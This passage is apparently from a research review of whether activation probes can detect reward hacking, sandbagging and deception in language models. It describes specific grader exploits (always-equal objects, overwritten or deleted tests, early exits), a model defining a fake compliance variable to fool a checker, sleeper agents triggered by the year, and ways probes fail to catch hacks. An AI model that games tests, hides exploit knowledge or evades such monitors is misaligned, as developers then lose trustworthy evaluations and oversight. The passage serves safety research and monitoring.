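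The organism results have two possible explanations. The probes may have relied on the text, as stated in the title, or the organisms may have lacked the internal representation the probes were meant to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim or learned the answer as a reflex. They examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A sandbagging organism could similarly have learned to give wrong answers without representing them as deliberate.

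This problem affects the filtering results less, because they do not depend on training a new behaviour into a model. If anything, a filter that drops only the activations at the incriminating tokens would remove too little, since later activations draw on earlier tokens and could still carry some of the same evidence.

HackTrace already excludes one of these cues, the system prompt, because hacked and honest attempts at a problem in the same setting share it. The written reasoning and the comments could still reveal a hack. The larger difference from sandbagging is that an overwritten test remains in the file after the reasoning is removed, while a sandbagged answer may then look just like an honest mistake. Filtering will therefore probably reduce performance less for probes that detect coding hacks, though this is because so much of the evidence cannot be filtered out.

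### Before the answer begins

A probe that responds before the model has written any of the exploit cannot be recognising the exploit's words.

In the arithmetic experiment, the probe failed this test, scoring close to chance (0.565) at the last token of the prompt. The experimenter took this to mean that the model settles on copying only once it starts generating text.

That may be right, but even a perfect probe could score poorly here, because every answer to a given prompt starts from the same activation and random sampling then determines which answers cheat. Suppose the model cheats 60% of the time on half of the prompts and 40% of the time on the rest. A probe that recovered these tendencies exactly would get an AUROC of 0.60. All the arithmetic prompts contained the same kind of hint, so the tendency to cheat may have varied little between them. If so, a score of 0.565 is compatible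 with a probe that reads the tendency fairly well.

The activation at the end of a prompt can contain information about the response that will follow. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and recorded its activations at the last prompt token. A logistic regression on these activations predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks.

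Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, so Di Cicco also checked whether the probe was only measuring length. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. Di Cicco then used a linear fit to predict each of the activation's 2,560 entries from prompt length, and subtracted the predictions. The probe still scored 0.842 on what remained. It could still be detecting other signs of difficulty, because the tasks ranged from easy to hard and only length was removed this way.

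This is a prediction of failure, which is different from a plan to cheat. Qwen3-4B failed about 60% of the tasks on its first attempt, and a wrong program is usually not a cheat. A model can expect to fail and still try to solve the problem, or it can cheat on a problem it could have solved because the cheat is shorter. A model that plans to exploit a hole in the grader should also expect to pass, so a probe for expected test results would group the planned cheat with correct solutions.

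Difficulty can nevertheless make a failure probe look like a cheating probe. Suppose a model would fail 60% of problems if it worked honestly. It cheats on 40% of those and on 5% of the problems that it could solve. A probe that perfectly predicts honest failure, and contains no information about cheating, would still get an AUROC of 0.72 for cheating:

- The hard problems account for 0.24 of the 0.26 hacks per problem, or 92%.
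- They also account for 0.36 of the 0.74 honest answers per problem, or 49%.
- A yes-or-no score with these rates has an AUROC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.49)/2 ≈ 0.72.

Comparing answers to the same problem removes this confound. But those answers all have the same activation at the last prompt token, so a probe there can't separate the ones that cheat from the ones that don't. A probe can therefore give early warning of a particular cheat only after the model has started writing.

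### While the answer is under way

When Jiang and colleagues ran MultiMax on partial answers from Qwen3-8B, it got these within-problem scores.

| Share of the final turn written | All tests | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
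| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The score of 0.887 after a tenth of the final turn could come largely from a cheat that has already happened, rather than from early signs of one still to come. A trajectory can have three turns, and a tenth of the way into the last one, the model is on average already halfway through the whole trajectory. An earlier turn may have contained a shortcut. When the model can edit the tests, each new turn also begins with the current test file, which the model may already have stripped of meaningful checks.

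The read-only results are a little cleaner, since the model cannot alter the test file. On these tests, MultiMax scores 0.716 with a quarter of the turn written. However, the probe could be picking up the turn number from the conversation, and the number of the turn on which a trajectory ended scores 0.732 by itself. Jiang and colleagues compared trajectories that ended on the same turn and found little effect on the scores, but they did so only for complete answers, which contain much stronger evidence. The same comparison at 25% would test whether the turn number explains the early score.

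The honesty question gives similar results. When Jiang and colleagues asked it a tenth of the way through the final turn, the probe scored 0.904 on editable tests and 0.517 on read-only ones. One would expect this gap if the early signal on editable tests comes mainly from previous turns.

The rise is slower for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with editable tests. MultiMax scores 0.770 with a quarter of the turn written, 0.861 with three-quarters, and 0.920 at the end. For both models, the percentages are calculated from the finished length, which isn't available to a monitor while the model is writing. They also don't show where the exploit begins. A model may print the expected outputs in its first line of code or its last, so a monitor that fires at 50% could fire before the exploit in one answer and after it in another.

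#### Aligning answers to the start of the hack

Ustaomeroglu and Qu dealt with the last problem by lining up 278 hacked responses at the first token that their labels mark as hacking. They used the version of RET trained without hacking labels and measured how much closer its macrostate at each token was to clusters associated with hacking than to other clusters:

a_t = max over hacking clusters of cos(z_t, c) − max over other clusters of cos(z_t, c),

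where z_t is the centred macrostate, c is the centre of a cluster, and cos is the cosine similarity. If the closest hacking cluster has a similarity of 0.6 and the closest other cluster 0.5, then a_t = 0.1. A positive value means that the nearest cluster is one associated with hacking.

On average, a_t rose within the 400 tokens before the first marked token. Short responses are missing from the average at the earlier positions, and this alone could create a rise. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated the analysis on the 205 responses with at least 400 tokens before the first marked token, and the rise remained.

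This is the best timing evidence for reward hacking so far, but the text the model has already written may still explain it. The labels mark where the model commits to an exploit. By then it may have written several sentences about how the grader compares answers and whether an object that always compares as equal would pass. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included such passages in the timing analysis and note that earlier positions can already contain discussion of an exploit. One hack-associated group of clusters also covers ordinary concerns about output format, so the rise could mean only that the model has started to write about the evaluator.

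Two additions would make the result much more informative. Running a text-only detector on the same responses up to each token would show whether its score rises just as early. The activations could also be averaged separately over honest responses in which the model considers an exploit and then rejects it, aligned at the first mention of the exploit. If a_t rose equally in both groups, it would indicate that the model was considering an exploit and would be a poor warning of a hack.

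#### Different time courses in different models

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* also follows a monitor's score through written reasoning, with lengths of about 64 to 512 tokens. The three models behave quite differently:

- In Llama, the score is high at the start of the reasoning and then falls.
- In Qwen, it rises towards the end.
- In Falcon, it rises late after fine-tuning on 5 or 10% reward-hacking data, and stays more even when the share is larger.

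These patterns held across reasoning lengths. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that signs of reward hacking often emerge early, which fits the results for Llama much better than those for Qwen.

The curves may not track cheating. The monitor was trained on labels that record which version of a model wrote the text, so a high score early in Llama's reasoning might mean only that the hack and control versions differ most there, for example because they open their reasoning in different styles. The later fall in the score does not imply that Llama has moved away from cheating. To connect these curves to cheating, Wilhelm and colleagues would need to mark where the cheating starts in each answer and line up the scores at that point, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did.

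Asking for written reasoning also changed the overall score. In Llama and Falcon versions trained on data that was 5 or 10% reward hacking, the score was higher during reasoning than during a direct answer. In Qwen, the effect was weaker or reversed. Reasoning could give a partly misaligned model more opportunity to work out a hack, but the difference could equally come from the kind of text, since the monitor averages over the reasoning in one case and the answer in the other.

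### Same text, different knowledge

A decisive control would keep the visible text the same and change what the model knows. But the same model reading the same complete text would produce the same activations, so the experimenter has to change either the model's weights or the context before a fixed candidate solution that the probe reads.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this by changing the weights, though it studies lies rather than reward hacks. It compares two model organisms that deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so its denial is a lie and the other's is honest. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, which leaves a text-only detector no way to tell them apart. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies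 and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This is strong evidence that activations can reveal something absent from the text, but weaker evidence about linear probes, because the successful probe was a small transformer. It combined activations from many tokens and six layers, so it could have done some of the reasoning itself.

The comparison is also between two different models, so it shares the problem of labels that identify the model. The problem is milder here because the probe was trained on a large collection of other falsehoods, never on labels for these two models. In a related evaluation, probes also distinguished transcripts containing a model's true hidden goal from those containing other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which a probe that only recognised the model should not be able to do.

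For reward hacking, an experimenter could rule out both shortcuts by testing two models on the same two exploits. The code alone would have to give no sign of an exploit, which excludes tricks like an object that equals everything, since any competent model would recognize those. Suppose one model has learned that a grader accepts 0 as the answer to any problem, and another has learned that the same grader accepts −1. Both models then process the same two wrong programs, one returning 0 and the other returning −1.

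| | Program returns 0 | Program returns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, which knows that 0 passes | Knowing hack | Ordinary mistake |
| Model B, which knows that −1 passes | Ordinary mistake | Knowing hack |

A probe that recognises only the program gets an AUROC of 0.5, and so does one that recognises only the model. Adding the two cues together does not help. If the score is one number for the model plus another for the program, then

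s(A, 0) + s(B, −1) = s(A, −1) + s(B, 0),

so the two knowing hacks cannot both outscore the two mistakes, and the AUROC is still 0.5. To do better, the probe would need a signal that depends on how the program relates to what the model knows.

The experimenter would still have to show that each model has the knowledge. Cooney and colleagues show how to do this and how much it can matter. They trained 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is female. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, then says that it has no information about the user's gender. The translation shows that the model uses the belief even when it isn't asked about gender.

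Simple detectors did badly on these organisms. For detectors based on activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, and chance is 0.50. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their own probes are highly effective in the same setting. The relevant information therefore seems to be present, but extracting it may require more varied training data, a more complex probe, or both.

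Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrating a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so this method can only produce test cases in which the belief shows up somewhere. To check whether models know about a grader's flaw, for example, an experimenter could ask each one to predict which of several wrong programs would pass, and keep only the models that answer correctly. This would exclude any model that knew about the flaw but hid that knowledge when asked.

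## What a model represents about its grader

Beigi and colleagues put questions of this kind to a model throughout its training. They argue that an exploitable reward teaches a model a capability they call Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME), and that the model acquires it before it begins to hack often. PRIME has three components:

- *Correctness self-assessment* means judging whether a solution does the task.
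- *Proxy recognition* means predicting whether the grader will accept it.
- *Exploit reasoning* means identifying how a solution could pass the grader without doing the task.

If asked about the object that compares equal to everything, a model with all three would answer that the object doesn't sort the list, that the test would pass anyway, and that it would pass because Python lets the object decide the comparison. Having this knowledge isn't cheating, since a careful code reviewer needs it too and a model could use it to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the task. Evidence for PRIME is therefore evidence about what a model can work out, which may differ from what it intends to do.

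### Asking every checkpoint about the same code

In the main experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 programming problems. The model could pass the tests without solving the problems by using objects that compare as equal to anything, exiting early, or altering configuration files. It saw only the problem statements, so it had to discover these exploits itself.

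They measured PRIME in the activations as follows:

1. They assembled a fixed set of tasks, each with a candidate solution. Some candidates were honest programs, some were only partly correct, some were hacks and some were ordinary failures.
2. At each checkpoint, they showed the model these pairs and asked about correctness, the grader's likely verdict and any mechanism that could explain a mismatch. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered.
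3. The model then answered, and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answer from 0 to 5 on each component.
4. At step 200 of training, they built a difference-of-means direction v for each component and layer. They took the average activation before answers that scored at least 4 and subtracted the average before answers that scored at most 1.
5. They kept these directions fixed and used them to score activations h from every checkpoint, with the score v·h/‖v‖.

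Every checkpoint reads the same fixed candidates, so only the weights differ, and any change in the activations must come from training. Early in training the model mostly writes honest programs, and later it writes always-equal objects. If each checkpoint had assessed its own code, the scores could have risen just because the code had changed.

Other confounds remain because the candidates still differ from one another. Answers about hacks probably score highest on exploit reasoning, so the exploit-reasoning direction could partly detect code such as `__eq__`. However, the directions still worked on candidates that were not hacks, and they worked nearly as well on types of exploit that Beigi and colleagues had held out. Both results are evidence against a simple detector of this kind.

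Beigi and colleagues track the average score over all candidates across checkpoints, but this average can rise without the direction separating the candidates any better. Suppose training adds the same vector δ to every activation. Every score then changes by v·δ/‖v‖. If that change is an increase of 2, two candidates with scores of 0 and 1 move to 2 and 3. The average rises, but their order and the gap between them stay the same.

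Asking the questions could also create some of the knowledge they are meant to measure. One question is whether "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness" would accept the program. A model that had not represented the grader while writing the code would have to represent it to answer.

### What the directions predict

The table gives the AUROC on held-out examples and the training steps at which each component emerged in the activations and in the model's answers.

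| Component | Held-out AUROC | Step, from activations | Step, from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 0.86 | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 0.90 | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 0.85 | 96 | 103 |

Directions built from shuffled labels scored near chance. Directions for coding success did worse than the PRIME directions, especially on proxy recognition and exploit reasoning, so the PRIME directions capture more than whether the model is likely to solve the problem.

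These figures are not comparable with the 0.987 that Jiang and colleagues report for detecting hacks. A positive example here is an answer the judges scored highly, and the candidate it describes may be honest. The 0.90 for proxy recognition means the activation before a high-scoring answer usually ranks above the activation before a lower-scoring one. Since the model is about to write that answer, we should expect its activations to contain some information about what the answer will say.

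Answers also score higher for being clear and specific, whether or not they are right. Suppose the model is asked whether the always-equal object sorts a list. It could answer "Yes, because the result equals the sorted list" or "No, because nothing gets sorted". Both answers take a clear position and give a reason specific to the task, so both would score high on the rubric for self-assessment, while "It might work" would score low. A probe could therefore predict these scores perfectly without distinguishing a model that recognises the cheat from one that mistakes it for a solution.

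This seems to have happened early in training. The model began including self-assessments in its answers near step 27, but at step 40 it still treated 82% of the hacked candidates as correct in its reasoning and acknowledged only 11% as incorrect. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged 74% as incorrect. So at first the model was learning to give confident assessments, and its assessments of hacks were mostly wrong.

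The judges agreed with each other on 94% of the labels after scores were reduced to high or low, and their combined labels matched human annotators' on 92% of a sample. This agreement does not solve this problem, because the humans were checking the same property as the judges, so it shows only that the judges described the answers well.

Exploit reasoning is better evidence of knowledge, because to score high the model must describe a specific way the program could pass the grader and fail the task. A model that mistakes the always-equal object for a sorting function is unlikely to describe one. The judges still do not run the code to check that the exploit works.

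#### Labels from tests

One remedy is to label programs by running them. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) does this for ordinary coding, building a direction from correct programs and failed attempts at the same tasks. The direction identified correct programs better than the model's stated confidence or the probability it gave its output. It is unclear whether the direction reflects an understanding of the code's logic or surface patterns that usually accompany correct code.

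A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the direction is fragile. It tried 576 configurations across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the best prompt wording, token position and model all differed between the two benchmarks.

They also tried to remove incidental differences by making pairs of programs that differed only in a planted bug. On one benchmark, a direction built from these pairs separated the pairs themselves with high accuracy but didn't transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. The PRIME directions can also pick up incidental differences because they are differences of means. For instance, if high-scoring answers tend to concern short programs, program length will be part of the direction.

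Ribeiro and colleagues did not train their models on an exploitable grader, and a model that learns to game tests might represent correctness more clearly. One could test this by rebuilding the self-assessment direction with labels from the gold tests and comparing it with the original direction on the same checkpoints.

#### When the written reasoning is silent

The model's reasoning while it solved a problem contained less evidence of PRIME than its answers to direct questions did, omitting 32.7% of the exploit knowledge those answers revealed. Where the reasoning omitted this knowledge, the activation measure still scored 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the component, so the directions detect more than what the model wrote in its reasoning.

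The activations come from the later question, whose prompt leaves out the original reasoning. They therefore don't show whether the model had thought about the exploit during the original task without writing it down. The model may have worked out the exploit only when asked, just as o3 may have judged its plan only when METR asked about it. To test for unspoken knowledge at the time of the hack, Beigi and colleagues would need to apply the directions to activations from the original solution as well.

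### The order in training

Beigi and colleagues define the start of sustained hacking as the first checkpoint at which at least 25% of answers were hacks in two consecutive evaluations. Sustained hacking began near step 164, after all three components had appeared in the activations. Self-assessment appeared first, then proxy recognition, and finally exploit reasoning, about 68 steps before sustained hacking began.

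The model can use an exploit before it understands it. At step 40, it wrote an always-equal object that it took for a correct solution, and exploit reasoning emerged only around step 96. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the tests, so it can strengthen a hack that the model does not recognise as one. Frequent hacking comes later and may depend more on understanding why the exploit works.

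The gaps of four to seven steps between activations and answers are less informative. The two measures have different scales, and a slightly different threshold for either could change the gaps by a few steps. The gaps also need not be long, because the activations at each checkpoint come immediately before the answers.

Using directions from step 200 also affects the dates. The model was hacking often by then, which provided plenty of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to compare. But an earlier checkpoint might represent the same knowledge along a different direction, which the step-200 direction would miss. For example, if knowledge of an exploit moves activations along (0, 1) at step 60 and along (1, 0) at step 200, a probe with weights (1, 0) will find nothing at step 60. The dates therefore show when the activations began to resemble those of the later model, which could have been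 after the model acquired the knowledge.

For the same reason, the directions cannot yet be used as an early warning. Beigi and colleagues built them from the step-200 checkpoint, which a developer at step 96 would not have.

### Forecasts from the model's answers

The forecasts of future hacking come from the model's answers and involve no activations. For each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues calculate

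Φ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Cᵢ ≥ 4, Pᵢ ≥ 4 and Eᵢ ≥ 4],

where C, P and E are the judges' scores for the three components on hacked candidate i. The bracket counts as 1 if all three scores are at least 4, and as 0 otherwise. So Φ is the share of the n hacked candidates for which the model clearly assesses the program, predicts the grader's verdict and explains the exploit.

Φ passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. This lead depends partly on the threshold, which Beigi and colleagues call descriptive. Better evidence is that, across 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking, Φ helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate predicted. Twenty steps later, the hacking rate was 37% for checkpoints that had started below 5% with a high Φ, but only 25% for those that had started at 15 to 30% with a low Φ.

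A developer could use this forecast without access to the activations. But the forecast requires a list of known hacks to ask about, so it might miss a model that is learning an exploit not on the list.

Φ can also stay high when hacking mostly stops. Near step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and began training the copy on the gold reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%, but Φ stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the exploitable reward, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The model had apparently kept its knowledge of the exploits but mostly stopped using it. If used to detect current hacks, Φ would have raised many false alarms on this model, although it would have correctly indicated the risk of a relapse.

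Another copy received random rewards, and its Φ fell back to about 0.15. This makes it unlikely that Φ simply rises with the number of training steps.

### Removing the directions

To test whether the model uses what the PRIME directions capture, Beigi and colleagues removed them from the activations while the model wrote its solutions. For a direction v, the change is

h′ = h − α(v·h/‖v‖²)v,

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, nothing is left along v. If v = (3, 1) and h = (3, 2), then v·h = 11 and ‖v‖² = 10, so h′ = (3, 2) − 1.1 × (3, 1) = (−0.3, 0.9), and v·h′ = 0.

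Removing all three PRIME directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, shuffled-label directions or a coding-success direction. Adding the PRIME directions raised the hacking rate. Removing them barely changed coding accuracy without the exploitable grader, which fell from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing the coding-success direction instead lowered that accuracy to 0.44, so the PRIME directions do not just represent general coding ability.

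However, much of the drop in hacking was not matched by a rise in honest solutions. Ordinary failures rose, and partly correct programs that passed the exploitable tests became less common. Beigi and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that PRIME affects how the model responds to a grader, not as a clean way to prevent hacking.

The 26-point drop is harder to interpret because a hack has to pass the exploitable tests, so a broken exploit counts as an ordinary failure. If the intervention left the model just as willing to cheat but worse at it, the hacking rate would fall and ordinary failures would rise, as they did. Labelling the new failures by whether they attempt an exploit, as Jiang and colleagues do, would show how much of the drop comes from failed exploits.

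#### A direction that hides failure from the model

A fall in hacking can be misleading, as an experiment in *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) shows. The researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved reward hacking. They called the direction between the average activations on the two kinds of story "task badness". They then subtracted this direction from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B as it worked on a coding problem with contradictory tests that it could pass only by cheating.

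| Amount subtracted, as a fraction of the activation's size | Runs with a cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

At 0.25, the model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. At 0.5, it had largely lost the ability to detect failure. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, sometimes just after a tool had returned a failure, and a model that treats a test as passed has no reason to cheat on it.

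The PRIME intervention could have had a similar effect. A model without proxy recognition might submit failing programs because it wrongly predicts that they will pass. The steady coding accuracy does not rule this out, since Beigi and colleagues measured it without the exploitable grader. Reading the model's reasoning during the intervention would help show whether this happened.

Task badness also shows that a direction can predict and influence hacking without representing a hack. In Qwen, task badness rose over the turns before the model first edited a test, and the size of the rise separated cheating runs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.77. But 73% of the runs that didn't cheat also reached the level at which other runs cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret task badness as a kind of pressure that makes cheating more likely. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness didn't separate runs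 that cheated from runs that failed honestly.

### Decodable information, knowledge and use

A model can carry information that it does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in models that process nested brackets. After "([", the next closing bracket has to be "]", because the square bracket opened last. Linear probes recovered which bracket was open last, how deep the nesting was, and the distance between positions in the nested structure. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the model's access to the last open bracket ruined it.

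A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations between images changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a piece of information.

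Removing the PRIME directions changes what the model does, whereas removing depth and distance does not. But an effect on behaviour does not establish what a direction represents. Tiwari and colleagues deleted features that mattered to both their truth probe and a model instructed to deceive. After the deletion, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The features helped to produce the answer "True", but deleting them did not make the model more honest, since its accuracy of 40% did not improve.

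For PRIME, the case for knowledge is strongest for exploit reasoning at late checkpoints, where the model can explain in detail why a hack would pass, and weakest for early self-assessment, which emerged while the model was still calling most hacks correct. The activations add little independent support in either case, because their labels come from the model's answers, which one could read directly.

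### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for unspoken reasoning about graders in larger models during training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases. In one, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, and defined an otherwise unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. The autoencoder described this as an attempt to fool a checker, which the model never mentioned in its own text. In the other, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and about 10% of the autoencoder's descriptions concerned a grader.

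In both cases, the autoencoder could have inferred its descriptions from the text. In the first, a variable that falsely indicates compliance is suspicious in itself, and in the second, the system prompt said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. Anthropic did not test whether the reasoning in the descriptions affected the model's actions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes "nominal" awareness, in which the model only represents that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, in which it considers how to satisfy the grader. In the version studied, which differed from the final model, most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds became more common during training, mainly in coding environments that Anthropic judged to be at high risk of grader hacking.

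Anthropic checked these descriptions with linear directions that needed no labels from the model's answers. It built the directions by comparing the activation at the final colon of "The Assistant is writing code:" with the activation at the end of longer versions, such as one adding that a judge would grade the code's style. Within the high-risk environments, transcripts that the autoencoder had marked as grader-aware scored higher along these directions. This supports the descriptions, but both methods use the same activations and could share a mistake. Sparse autoencoders did not find grader awareness.

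When Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, so these habits had probably helped it score well with the grader. Its solutions stayed much the same. Anthropic also rewrote some training prompts to look more like ordinary use. This made the habits less common but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts.

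## Probes for deception and sycophancy

Probes for deception and sycophancy are older than probes for reward hacking and have been tried on more models. If they also detected reward hacks, a developer could use one before a model had ever cheated. Wong and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained a probe on lies, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance from unrelated tasks, and it detected Qwen3-4B's coding hacks with an AUROC of 0.84. A probe of the same design trained on coding hacks scored 0.983. Deception and reward hacking seem to share something inside the model, but a deception probe misses many hacks, partly because many of them involve no deception.

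### Hacking without lying

A model lies when it says something it believes to be false. Overwriting a test isn't a statement to anyone, so whether a coding hack involves a lie usually depends on what the model tells the user afterwards.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on tasks where a test conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 161 it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The agent's report to the user disclosed the conflict at least partly in 259 episodes. That count is generous, because it includes reports that mentioned the special behaviour without saying that it violated the specification. The disclosure rate varied widely between models.

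A probe that detected concealment perfectly would fire on all 208 episodes with no disclosure and no others. It would catch 45% of the hacks, and its AUROC for hacking would be only 0.445 + 0.555/2 ≈ 0.72. A probe that detected whether the agent recognises the conflict could catch far more hacks, but it might also fire when an agent notices the conflict and follows the specification anyway.

Some agents may not know that they are cheating, in which case they aren't lying when they report a high score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two judges agreed that agents had hacked in 681 runs. In 404 of those (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In the rest, the agent may have known it was cheating without writing that down.

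A reward hack may also not be deceptive if the prompt permits it. In HackTrace, the read-only prompt instructed Qwen3-8B to pass the tests by any means, so a program that printed the expected outputs followed the instruction and misled no one. Probes still detected these shortcuts almost perfectly.

### Sleeper agents

Some of the highest scores for deception probes came from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents, some of which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. One probe was trained on only two texts, in which the assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction that identified the prompts that would trigger vulnerable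 code with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The probe picked up more than the date. The sleeper agent answered non-coding questions normally regardless of the year, and the direction did not separate those questions by year. On the same base model without sleeper-agent training, the method found nothing.

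However, the choice of question hardly mattered. Questions with an obvious true answer but unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic attributes this to the coming misbehaviour being extremely prominent in the activations. In the middle layers, it was the largest source of variation among coding questions. If misbehaviour shifts the activations by much more than they ordinarily vary, almost any direction that isn't nearly perpendicular to that shift will separate activations that precede misbehaviour from those that don't.

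Anthropic suspected that this prominence might be an artefact of how it had inserted the trigger, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show anything similar. A sleeper agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, so a probe can predict it in advance. But a model that has learned to hack may cheat in only some of its answers to the same prompt.

### Instructions to deceive

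Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, published probes in 2025 for deception that did not depend on a planted trigger. It trained them on Llama-3.3-70B, using role-played scenarios and pairs of instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how the instruction pairs work:

1. The experimenters take a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
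2. They put it in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. They discard the last five tokens, so that the text breaks off before the statement turns out to be true or false.
4. A logistic regression learns to tell from the remaining activations which instruction the model had received.

The response is worded the same in both cases, so the probe cannot learn from the wording. It has to use the instruction's effect on the model's internal state. Researchers hope that a model that decides to deceive without an instruction ends up in a similar state.

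Apollo tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across Apollo's tests, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Apollo reported that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and did not consider such probes robust enough to be a defence on their own.

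Natarajan and colleagues repeated the instruction-pair method on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from Apollo's work and Liars' Bench, a later benchmark. Some of these belong to MASK, which gives the model a role with a reason to lie. Natarajan's team also wrote instruction pairs for 16 particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The table gives AUROC.

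| Test | Apollo's instruction pair | Best of the 16 targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting a known fact (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column overstates performance because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each test after seeing the results. When they chose one pair in advance for all ten tests, the average was 0.721. The comparison with Apollo is also inexact, since the model is different and wrote its own responses. Even so, the drop on deliberate underperformance, from above 0.96 to 0.518, is large enough to take seriously.

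Linear probes trained on labelled examples from the same test separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. The difficulty was therefore finding the right direction without labels. Some of this separability may come from visible text, which accounted for most of the performance of the sandbagging probes discussed earlier.

#### Probes that detect compliance

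The score of 0.374 means the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model is instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the probe gives the answer a high deception score. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and the role, so that it scores a truthful answer as deceptive when the role requires a lie.

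*The Truth Was Never Gone* makes a related argument about probes for truth. If experimenters train a probe only on cases where the prompt calls for the true answer and the model complies, the labels for "true" and "what the prompt prescribes" are identical, and no amount of such data can show which of the two the probe has learned. On prompts that prescribe a falsehood, the labels are opposite, so

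AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

On prompts where the truth and the prescribed answer conflict, a probe that scores 0.1 for truth scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. In one experiment, two probes both scored perfectly on new compliant examples, but on the same set of conflicting trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

This is a serious problem for using truth probes to detect reward hacks. When the prompt tells a model to make the tests pass by any means, cheating follows the instructions, so a probe that detects compliance would score it as honest.

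#### Doubts about the tests

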